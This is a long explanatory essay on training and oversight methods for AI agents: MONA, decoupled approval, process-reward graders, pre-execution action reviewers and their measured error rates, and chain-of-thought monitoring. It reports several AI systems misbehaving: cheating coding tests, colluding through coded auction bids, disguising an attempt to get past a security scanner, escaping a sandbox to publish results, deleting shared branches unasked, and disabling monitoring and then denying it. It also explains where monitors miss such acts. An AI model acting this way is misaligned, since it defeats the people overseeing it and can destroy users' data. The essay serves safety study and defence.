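Another experiment tested whether MONA removes the incentive to hack or only makes the agent less likely to discover the hack. It started with an agent that always hacked. MONA replaced the hack with the intended behaviour in about as many updates as an untrained agent needed to learn the task, and the results were similar in all three runs. Since the agent already knew the hack, MONA must have changed its incentives. The approval was again error-free, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably MONA would remove an established hack if the overseer made mistakes.

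### An auction without lasting collusion

Farquhar and colleagues built another environment, in which two agents competed in a series of auctions. Each agent had a limit for every auction, and the winner's reward was its limit minus the price it paid. Each agent had the higher limit in exactly half of the auctions. In some versions, the agents could send each other messages.

The researchers expected ordinary training over the whole series to teach the agents to collude, so that the agent with the higher limit would win each auction for as little as a penny and both would profit over time. Under MONA, which trained the agents on one auction at a time, the researchers expected each agent to start with a low bid and gradually go up to its limit.

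The MONA agents behaved as expected, but the ordinary agents ended up behaving the same way. During training, the ordinary agents did try to collude. Some shared their limits openly, and others dropped hints, such as saying that they wouldn't push very hard in this round. In one code, an opening bid of 0.0001 meant a high limit and 0.01 meant a low one. Their rewards rose sharply during these periods, but the collusion never lasted. The researchers think this was probably because two agents were learning at once and the attempts were much longer than in the other language tasks.

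The auction couldn't show whether MONA prevents collusion, because ordinary training did not produce any that lasted. The researchers left it out of their main results and described it in an appendix. In early versions of the test-writing task, the model also tried to hack so rarely that both methods produced safe agents. The three main environments are therefore ones where the hack did appear, so they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training would lead to multi-step hacks elsewhere.

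### From small tasks to working agents

Both language tasks in which MONA succeeded had only two steps, whereas a working agent may take hundreds. The longer sequences come from a 4 × 4 grid, where the researchers could calculate the right move for every position. The model used in both language tasks, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is also far weaker than current models, and it could not reason privately before acting. A current agent can write long thoughts within a single step, so it has more opportunity to work out a hack that training never rewarded.

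Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but had not achieved them. They started with much more complex coding and multi-agent tasks, but the agents available at the time rarely found reasonable strategies for reinforcement learning to build on. He accepted the criticism that nobody would build a coding agent the way the test-writing task did. By June 2025, he expected realistic experiments to be much easier.

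As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of MONA on a current language-model agent. In a March 2026 paper, Heath also tried approval scores learned by a model, but all the experiments used the Camera Dropbox environment.

Reward hacking is a practical problem in current coding agents. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from Xiaomi, describes agents that were supposed to repair bugs in software projects. Some found a published fix and used it to write their own, so passing the tests didn't show that they could have worked out the repair themselves. The developers trained the model on examples in which it notices such faulty reasoning and corrects it. They also prepared the environments to prevent leaks, used a separate "hack agent" to search for any that remained, and audited the training as it ran.

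This is a multi-step hack, because finding the published fix earns no reward until the agent uses it. MONA would not credit the search with the reward for passing the tests. But an overseer asked whether the search would help repair the bug might well say yes, since looking for an existing solution is often good engineering. MONA would then reinforce the search unless the overseer knew the task did not allow it.

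## Building an approval signal that does not depend on outcomes

Under MONA, the overseer should approve a step based on whether it looks useful before its outcome is known. If the overseer waits to see whether the tests pass and then approves whatever came before, the agent again has an incentive to carry out multi-step hacks. An overseer who approves of copying a published fix has made a mistake, but the approval is still based on the step itself.

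This rule leaves overseers a lot of freedom. Farquhar and colleagues suggest hand-written scoring rules, human ratings, models that learn to predict those ratings, and AI graders that check steps against written principles. Slow or expensive approval methods are also acceptable, because an overseer can grade recorded steps long after the agent took them, as long as the overseer doesn't see what happened next. The overseer may use anything that happened before the step, such as the results of earlier tool calls. But the rule excludes several automatic methods for scoring steps.

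### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six constructions in roughly decreasing order of safety. To compare them, suppose an agent building the like button proposes to loosen a test so that it accepts any number of likes. The agent will write the counter next, and the task ends with a reward of 1 if the tests pass. Suppose also that the overseer's own counter would pass the original test 95% of the time, the agent's would pass it 40% of the time, and any counter would pass the loosened test. The table shows how much more approval the agent would get under each construction for loosening the test than for leaving it alone.

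| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Extra approval for loosening the test |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | None |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | None, unless the overseer mistakes it for a useful change |
| Asks a stronger predictor for the final score | Up to 0.60 |
| Finishes the task themselves in a copy of the project | 0.05 |
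| Has the agent finish the task in a copy of the project | 0.60 |
| Lets the agent finish the real task and uses its reward | 0.60 |

An overseer who imagines finishing the job themselves would plan to write a working counter. A looser test doesn't help with that, so the overseer gives it no approval. This is one of the safest constructions and the most restrictive, because the overseer cannot approve a step that they wouldn't know how to build on. If the agent proposes a kind of database the overseer doesn't know, it gets a low score even if the agent could have used the database well.

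The overseer can relax this by assuming that the agent will carry on, and judging how useful the step will be without watching what the agent does. People can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have produced or carried out, so the overseer can now approve the unfamiliar database if they see why it would help. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and say that their main experiments use this kind of approval.

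A stronger predictor might be a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on the result. Traders who know that the agent's counters usually fail will expect a higher score once the agent loosens the test. The overseer sees the forecast rise and approves the step without learning why it rose. Farquhar and colleagues warn of the same problem in their loan task, where traders might notice that a summary hints at the applicant's nationality, but they still count prediction markets as an acceptable source of approval. Much probably depends on the question asked. A forecast of the final score would reward the loosened test, but experts who honestly answered whether the change would help users get a working button would not.

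The last three constructions carry the task through to the end. When the overseer finishes it personally, the loosened test is worth only 0.05, because it just covers up the overseer's occasional mistakes. But if the agent can influence how the overseer finishes the task, for instance through the code it leaves behind, it has an incentive to set up a hack and steer the overseer into completing it unknowingly.

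When the agent itself plays the task out in a copy, it writes a broken counter that passes the loosened test, and this earns full approval. The incentives are the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the agent gains nothing by exploiting features of the real world that the copy lacks. If the agent instead plays out the real task and the overseer turns the final reward into approval, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

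The order is only rough. In this example, using the predictor is more dangerous than playing the task out with the overseer, because the predictor predicts a hack that the overseer would not commit.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that approval based on an expert's way of working doesn't limit the agent to the expert's level. Let V(s) be the return that the expert would get from situation s. If the approval for an action is the expected value of V in the next situation s′, MONA chooses the action that maximises

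r(s, a) + E[V(s′)].

The expert's usual action is one of the options, so with perfect optimisation the agent does at least as well as the expert from every situation. However, this guarantee applies only to the measured reward. If the overseer in the example is the expert, the agent can score 0.05 higher than the overseer by loosening the test.

### A frozen model brings the loan hack back

Farquhar and colleagues tried one of the riskier constructions in the loan task, where the agent summarises an application and then decides on it from the summary alone. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made its own decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent still trained on one step at a time.

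The agent still learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model detected it. When the researchers swapped the applicants' nationalities, the agent's decisions changed, as they had under ordinary training.

Slanting the summaries could raise their approval by as much as 0.6, because deciding by nationality instead of cash flow raises the average reward from 0.4 to 1.0. The frozen model did not need to learn a code, since almost any reader would respond to a gloomy summary. MONA removed the agent's incentive to coordinate with its future self but left its incentive to coordinate with the frozen model.

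This is consistent with the theorem about control incentives, under which a MONA agent always has an incentive to influence its present approval. The approval in this experiment included the result of a later decision, so a hack that was previously rewarded at the second step was now rewarded at the first.

### Asking about actions the agent did not take

Farquhar and colleagues compare their frozen-model setup to *decoupled approval*, an earlier method that addresses a different way actions can affect feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers agents that can tamper with feedback on its way from the overseer, for example by pressing a button that raises every score. Short-sighted training alone doesn't solve this, because a single action can raise its own score.

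Their solution is to draw two actions independently from the agent's policy at each step. The agent carries out one and asks the overseer about the other. Training uses the answer only to adjust how likely the agent is to choose the action it asked about.

Suppose a useful action deserves an approval of 1, while tampering deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives. If the overseer rates the action the agent took, tampering scores 10 and the useful action scores 1. Now suppose the agent chooses the action it takes and the action the overseer rates independently, with each choice equally likely to be the useful action or tampering. Tampering then adds 10 to half of the ratings for each action, so the useful action averages 6 and tampering averages 5. This preserves the 1-point difference in the approval they deserve.

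In general, let δ(s, k) be the true approval for action k and c the amount that tampering adds. Let g(k) be the change to the model that makes k more likely. The average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) g(k)] = E[δ(s, k) g(k)] + E[c] E[g(k)].

The last term splits this way because the action taken, which determines c, is independent of k. It equals zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to one, so the pushes towards different actions cancel out on average. Tampering therefore doesn't change the average update.

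The proof assumes that the approval is accurate enough that choosing the most approved action at each step also gives the best long-term result, and that tampering changes the feedback on every question by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider the second assumption too strong for many real settings, because an action might raise the feedback only on questions about itself. For example, an email might persuade the overseer that sending such emails is a good idea.

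MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks even when approval is inaccurate, although poor approval makes the agent less useful. It leaves in place the incentive to influence approval of the current step. Decoupling weakens that incentive, so the two methods can complement each other. Decoupling would not have fixed the loan experiment, because an overseer who answers every question by running the task to the end is still reporting outcomes.

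A simpler way to protect the feedback is to have the overseer rate each action before the agent carries it out. Decoupling lets the overseer answer later, but many of the questions are then about actions the agent never took. Uesato and colleagues see this as a practical difficulty because the overseer has to imagine the results, though an overseer working with MONA has to do that anyway.

One test of decoupling used a 3D simulation in which an agent collects apples. The simulation stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks in the room, so an agent that moves the blocks changes its own feedback. With ordinary training, the agent tampered in 78% of episodes. A similar agent with short-sighted training on approval of the action taken tampered in 26%, and decoupling reduced this to 12%. In a second pair of agents, which used a policy-gradient method, decoupling reduced tampering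 from 18% to 6%. An agent that learned from true rewards it could not alter also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident.

Short-sighted approval thus accounted for most of the improvement. Agents trained this way tampered when their route to the apples took them past the blocks, but did not go looking for the blocks. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment assumed a good overseer and did not show how to get one.

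### Approval from trained classifiers

Heath tried to replace a perfect overseer with a learned one in Camera Dropbox, the grid task in which an agent can block a camera to push in a second box. He trained two simple classifiers on samples of the agent's moves. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to the hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

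In the best run with learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval in the original MONA experiment.

These figures come from very different amounts of training. Heath's runs lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, and the best lasted 1,536, while the original experiment ran for about a million. If a step is one move, as is usual in such counts, 1,536 steps is only about 31 attempts of the maximum length. Most settings also had only one run, and the training software differed from the original in several ways.

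The absence of hacking is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe. An agent that can rarely push in one box has few chances to block the camera and push in two. Heath points out that longer training could improve performance or lead to hacking. For the same reason, the 11.9% doesn't show that learned approval makes agents incapable. A more informative test would train agents with learned approval, perfect approval and ordinary rewards for the same number of steps, long enough for the ordinary agent to start hacking.

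Even a long run would leave out the difficulty of labelling examples of the hack, which somebody has to do to train the second classifier. Labelling is easy in a grid with a known trick, but MONA is meant for cases in which the overseer may not recognise the hack at all.

### What hindsight can do better

When an overseer judges a step in advance, the agent can influence what the overseer expects. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS*, using chatbots that give shopping advice. If a customer rates the conversation before buying anything, a chatbot can earn a high rating by exaggerating how well a product fits the customer's needs. In one example, a customer needed a screen with 8K resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two of the products had it, while one trained with hindsight truthfully said that none did.

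Their method simulates an outcome before the rating. A language model plays the customer and decides what to buy, and the simulation shows whether the product meets the customer's needs. A judge, also a language model, then rates the conversation. The simulator determines the outcome without using the chatbot's claims about the products, so although the chatbot can still influence what the customer buys, it cannot improve the outcome of buying a bad product by praising it.

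Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways. Participants gave a rating from 1 to 5 right after deciding what to buy, and another after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. The utility score was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and, for a suitable product, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

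| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely differed, so an overseer relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. This is strong evidence that foresight can fail badly even in a simple task.

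Some of the benefit probably doesn't require hindsight, though. The claim about the screens was already false when the chatbot made it, and a grader with access to the product list could have marked it down immediately. Giving a grader more facts about the present is compatible with MONA. Hindsight is harder to replace for questions whose answers nobody could have looked up, such as whether a course will suit a particular student.

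Farquhar and colleagues reply that flattery is a single-step hack, and that hindsight allows multi-step ones, as in the loan experiment. They think combining foresight with other ways of helping overseers judge individual steps will be safer for future superhuman systems. No experiment has settled this. Hindsight helped in the shopping simulator, where the outcome accurately showed whether the customer got what they needed, but did harm in the loan task, which rewarded decisions that matched a biased label.

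Some recent methods train agents using hindsight from the actual results of their actions. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) describes *hindsight self-distillation*, in which a model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees what the environment returned after an action and reassesses how likely each part of that action should have been. The student learns to match this assessment without seeing the result. *UniOPSD* (2026) combines hindsight with the final outcome, and reports that the two often disagree about particular actions even though they agree on average. These methods may produce capable agents, but their signals cannot serve as approval in MONA because they depend on outcomes.

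### Checking an approval signal for leaks

When a trained model gives the scores, it can be hard to spot that they depend on outcomes. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained an agent on a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent first played many games. The score for an action was the average final reward, discounted for delay, across all attempts in which the agent took that action in the same situation. A model learned to predict these averages, and the agent then trained to choose actions with high predicted scores. After three rounds, its success rate had risen from 64.9% to 88.1%.

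Four questions help to show whether such a signal depends on outcomes.

| Question | Answer for scores based on playing tasks out |
|---|---|
| Does the grader see anything that happened after the step? | No. The trained model reads only the situation so far and the proposed action. |
| Does anyone play the task out to produce the score? | Not at that point, but earlier attempts supplied the data. |
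| What labels did the grader learn from? | Average final rewards. |
| If a developer changed only the final reward and built the grader again, would the step's score change? | Yes. |

The last two answers show that the signal isn't safe, although the first makes it look safe. In the like-button example, a perfectly trained grader of this kind would give 1.0 for loosening the test and 0.4 for leaving it alone. Training the agent on one step at a time would not help, because each score already includes the later reward. The same applies to *AgentPRM* (2025), whose grader learns both the value of each action and the change in value from one step to the next. That change, which is a score for progress, also comes from the final reward, though it may sound like a judgement of the step itself.

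In Choudhury's game, the final reward was what the designer wanted, so the leak did no obvious harm. Separately, the agent learned to exploit the grader's errors in one long run, and the grader's scores kept rising while the agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70%. Choudhury tried to detect this with several graders trained on different parts of the data, but their scores all rose too. A second grader is therefore a poor check if it learned from the same kind of data as the first.

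The judge in PRO-CUA, the web-agent method of He and colleagues, does much better on the four questions. It scores clicks without anyone running them and doesn't learn from the results of the agent's attempts, so changing the final reward would not change its scores. It can still approve a useless or harmful click, but only by misjudging the click itself.

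## Approving or blocking actions before they run

An agent has to wait while a reviewer decides whether to allow an action, so coding agents send only some of their actions for review. Rules allow harmless actions, such as reading a file, and many others run in a sandbox that limits the damage they could do. A person or a reviewing model approves or blocks the rest.

OpenAI (2026) combines these controls when its own staff use Codex. The sandbox limits where Codex can write files. A network policy lets it reach expected websites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Rules let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox and can block specific dangerous ones. A reviewing model judges other requests to leave the sandbox, and the security team uses logs to investigate anything suspicious afterwards.

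### One request through Claude Code's auto mode

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to add the like button and then "clean up the old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on the same code). The agent reads the page template, edits it, and then tries to delete eleven branches from the server the whole team shares. Anthropic has recorded a similar deletion in its internal incident log.

In auto mode, each action goes through a fixed order of checks.

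| Check | What it does | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| The user's rules | Allow, block or ask about actions that match them | No rule covers deleting branches |
| Automatic approval | Allows read-only actions and most edits inside the project | The agent reads and edits the template |
| Fast filter | Decides whether to flag an action, without reasoning | It flags the deletion |
| Second look | Reasons about the flagged action, then allows or blocks it | It finds that the user never asked to delete shared branches |
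| Denial | Gives the agent a reason | The agent deletes only its own branch, or asks the user |

Some users have rules that allow every command beginning with "python", which would let an agent run almost anything without review. Auto mode disables such broad rules but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run the project's tests.

The fast filter and the second look use the same classifier and the same information, and differ only in the final instruction. The filter must answer with a single word and block if in doubt, while the second look must reason carefully. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower second look runs only occasionally. It can clear a harmless action that the filter flagged, but it does not review dangerous actions that the filter allowed.

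At launch, the classifier had more than twenty rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, trust unknown code or services, bypass review, or interfere with other people's work. If an action matches a rule, the classifier checks for exceptions and then for the user's authorisation. It treats anything the agent chose to do by itself as unauthorised, and it treats a user's "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. Anthropic later added *hard denies* for actions that a user cannot approve without leaving auto mode, such as sending secrets to an outside service.

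When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the agent to look for a safer way to continue and not to work around the block. False alarms are less disruptive as a result, because the agent can often finish the job another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March 2026, a run with no user present ended at that point. According to Anthropic's documentation from November, the agent now keeps working in such a run, though the blocked action still doesn't run.

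An agent can also delegate part of a job to a second agent. The second agent receives the instruction as if a user had written it, so anything the instruction asks for looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the instruction before the second agent starts, checks that agent's actions as it works, and reviews the whole record when it finishes. If the final review finds a problem, it only adds a warning to the second agent's report, because the actions have already run.

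Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026. By late November, it was the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

### Reviewing only what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. According to OpenAI, it reviews only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as edits outside the permitted folders and network requests that the sandbox has blocked. It would review a command that deletes branches on a shared server, but a command that deletes files inside the project can run without review. In Claude Code, a command that deletes project files would usually go to the classifier.

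In the snapshot of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer received 720 requests, each of which would have interrupted the user under manual approval. It approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews. A user can approve one denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still deny it.

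The code editor Cursor has a similar feature. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that its reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of conversations are interrupted at least once. The reviewer can open project files before deciding, so it can read a script the agent wants to run. To find unclear rules, Gomes and McPeak gave the reviewer the same case repeatedly. If it allowed the action six times and blocked it four times, the written policy usually needed more detail.

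These block rates measure how often a reviewer stops an action, but not how often its decisions are correct. Checking whether its decisions are correct requires actions that someone has already labelled as harmless or dangerous.

### What the error rates mean

Anthropic published three such tests of auto mode in March 2026.

| Test | Actions | Error counted | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
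| Real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If 10 of 10,000 reviewed calls were dangerous and the rates for real actions applied, the full system would catch about 8 dangerous calls (0.83 × 10). It would also block about 40 harmless ones (0.004 × 9,990), so about five in six blocks would be false alarms. The fast filter alone would catch about 9 dangerous calls but block about 850 harmless ones.

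A classifier that catches 83% of dangerous calls still leaves a considerable risk. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it stops all of ten dangerous calls is 0.83¹⁰, or about 16%.

The 17% figure is also very uncertain because it is based on only about nine missed actions. Its 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%, so the expected number of misses among ten dangerous calls could be from one to three. The false-positive rate is much more precise, with an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%.

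These intervals account only for random variation. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these actions to tune the fast filter, so the results may be better than they would be on new cases.

Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, but they don't say how many cases they used. Auto mode caught 83% of real overeager actions, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better, because synthetic cases may be easier to catch. In Anthropic's own tests, auto mode caught 94% of synthetic leaks, although leaks and overeager actions are different kinds of danger.

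To check for false alarms, Trębacz and colleagues looked at a sample of requests that users had approved. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them. This is a good sign for convenience but weaker evidence of safety, because users sometimes approve things they shouldn't.

An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested both products against prompt injection at Anthropic's request, running 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against its current models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the classifier had little left to prevent. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, though the sandbox may account for part of that reduction. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these results.

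### How well people review the same commands

A reviewing model that misses one in six dangerous actions may still be safer than a person who has stopped reading the approval prompts. Approving without reading, known as *approval fatigue*, is hard to measure from approval rates alone because most prompts are for harmless actions that a careful reviewer would also approve.

Some users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox.

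To measure people's attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and published the results in August 2026. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

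| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Having the testers check the commands that auto mode allowed would have added little, since they caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed.

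People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue may explain the drop, but testers who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach the fiftieth.

The study probably underestimates how careful people are with their own work. The testers were not working on their own code, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned permission prompts. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to support making auto mode the default. Even so, ordinary users would have to be several times more attentive than the testers to match auto mode on commands like these.

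Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

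None of this shows that auto mode is better than review by a careful expert. Anthropic said in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every action, and it still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Mistaking a request for consent

When auto mode misses a dangerous action, it is usually because its classifier infers more permission from the user's words than the user gave. For example, a user says "clean up the PR", and the agent tries to force-push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. The user wanted a tidier pull request but never agreed to overwrite anything. The classifier can make the same mistake when the user has approved a similar action earlier in the session.

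The classifier catches many mismatches of this kind. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing information, and auto mode blocked the agent when it tried to assign a role with full administrative control.

In March, Anthropic said it had tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no solution whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. By November, its documentation set a stricter standard for lifting a block. The user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" is not enough without the name of the branch. The approval covers one action unless the user says it applies more widely.

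In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how reviewers handle unclear permission. They gave three coding agents 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, with deliberately vague requests. In one task, a user asks the agent to remove old experiment files without saying whose. The answer key allows only the user's own files to be deleted, but the agent proposes deleting someone else's and the reviewer approves.

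The researchers later gave the reviewers the recorded actions again, once with the original request and once with a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to change.

| Product | Forbidden actions approved in the original run | Approved on re-check, original request | Approved on re-check, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 | 92% | 20–26% |
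| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 | 80% | 20% |

Of the 143 forbidden actions for the original requests, 132 were forbidden only by limits that appeared in neither the request nor the results of earlier tool calls, so the reviewers had no access to those limits. At best, the reviewers could have detected that the request was unclear and blocked the action until the user explained. They rarely did this well. Codex blocked 7% of the forbidden actions and 10% of the permitted ones, and the other two products also showed no reliable difference between the two rates.

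Stating the limits also reduced false alarms. Claude Code's reviewer blocked 2% of the permitted actions, down from 42%. A stronger reviewing model did not help Codex or Qwen Code, which suggests that the missing information mattered more than the reviewer's ability.

The samples are small and the reviewers are inconsistent. In three rounds of judging the same 24 Claude Code actions with the original requests, the same model missed 13, 10 and 16.

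*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier test of Claude Code alone on the same tasks, found that 81% of forbidden actions went through. Over a third of all actions that changed something were edits to project files, which skip the classifier, and some of these edits had the same effect as a command it would have reviewed. The classifier missed 70.3% of the forbidden actions it did judge. Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their tasks to be ambiguous.

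Stating limits clearly can also keep an agent from proposing forbidden actions in the first place. When Yang and colleagues ran the tasks again with the limits stated, the three agents proposed no forbidden actions in 384 attempts. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) took a set of harmless requests and removed the statement of what the agent was authorised to do. The rate of overeager behaviour in Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

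Yang and colleagues took their limits from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct. In practice, users won't always think of the limits that matter. A user who asks for old files to be deleted may not realise that the folder also contains a colleague's work, so they would have no reason to mention it.

Even a reviewer that is told the limits may still not enforce them. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one round with the limits stated, it rated 76 of the 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorised. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the effect would be small or reversible. This may be a sensible policy for minor changes, but it allows some actions that the user has not agreed to.

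Agents can also mistake an instruction for consent to something it didn't cover. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that turned off automatic alerts to the security team because it had earlier been told not to send messages during a Slack search. Another agent, asked to make a program match a reference version, removed its monitoring and then falsely denied doing so.

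### What a review of single actions cannot see

Suppose a user asks an agent to speed up a web server. The agent sets the server to record fewer events, then to keep those records for less time, and later turns off an alert that keeps firing because data is missing. Each change is a plausible way to reduce load or noise, but together they could leave the company unable to tell whether somebody had broken in.

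A reviewer with access to the earlier tool calls could notice the pattern, and auto mode's classifier has that access. But its task is to decide whether the next action is acceptable, and each of these actions is. Blocking every action that could contribute to some larger harm would make the agent nearly useless, since most large harms include ordinary steps.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods. During internal use, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised it so that the scanner no longer recognised it. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the overall result.

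OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that assesses where the whole trajectory is leading and can stop the session so the user can review it. In a small set of replayed tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It did not publish the rates, so it is hard to say how much the monitor improves on reviewing single actions.

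OpenAI also offers monitoring to developers who use its models in their own products. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that an action may finish before the monitor raises a concern, so developers who monitor the trajectory still need to review irreversible actions before they run.

A reviewer like Codex's never receives actions that stay inside the sandbox, which is reasonable as long as the sandbox holds. But in another incident with the long-running model, a user had told it to post its results only to Slack, while the instructions for the benchmark it was working on called for publishing them on GitHub. The model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and published the results. Earlier models had given up. A reviewer that judges only requests to leave the sandbox would not have seen any of that search, and the model did not ask for permission before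 publishing.

Finally, a reviewer cannot see an intention that the agent hides. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not protect against a model that schemes against its developers, because such a model could make a dangerous request look harmless. They recommend using other safeguards alongside it, including monitoring the model's chain of thought. Anthropic points out that blocking actions can still stop a model whose written reasoning conceals its aims, if the action itself breaks a rule.

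## How much a grader misses when it cannot see the reasoning

Researchers can measure what a grader or reviewer loses by ignoring an agent's thoughts. They collect trajectories in which they know whether the agent misbehaved, and have a *monitor*, usually a language model, judge each one twice, once with the agent's thoughts and once without. They then count how many more cases of misbehavior the monitor catches when it can see the thoughts.

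Comparing a monitor that sees the reasoning with one that doesn't is fair only if both flag the same share of honest trajectories. A monitor typically gives each trajectory a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. *Recall* is the share of bad trajectories it flags, or 1 minus the false-negative rate. A lower threshold raises recall but also flags more honest trajectories, as in these invented results.

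| What the monitor reads | Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | High | 1% | 40% |
| Actions | Low | 10% | 75% |
| Actions and thoughts | High | 1% | 70% |

When both monitors have a false-positive rate of 1%, reading the thoughts raises recall by 30 percentage points. The highest recall figures alone don't show this benefit, because the action-only monitor reaches its highest recall with a low threshold. With that threshold, it would raise 1,000 false alarms over 10,000 honest trajectories, compared with 100 for the monitor that reads thoughts.

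### Coding agents that cheated their tests

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published an early comparison, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They were training a reasoning model on coding tasks, with a reward for passing tests. The model learned to earn the reward without solving the task, either by ending the program before all the tests had run or by causing the tests to be skipped.

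The researchers used GPT-4o, a weaker model, as the monitor. It missed 40% of these hacks when it saw only the agent's actions and 5% when it could read the agent's thoughts.

The thoughts helped because the agent often wrote down its plan to cheat. A grader that read code perfectly would not have needed them, since the cheating was also in the code. But GPT-4o had to notice a few suspicious lines in a long trajectory, and a plainly worded plan is much easier to spot.

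These figures cover two known hacks by one model, so they don't show how often the monitor would catch an unfamiliar hack. They also come from an agent that had not yet been penalised for what it wrote in its reasoning. Such penalties can teach an agent to hide its plans.

### What the thoughts can add in theory

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, first published in February, give a formal definition of the uplift from reading thoughts. Let X be the prompt, Z the thoughts, O the final output or action, and Y the property that the monitor is looking for, such as whether the code cheats. The uplift is

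δ = α_CoT − α_Prompt.

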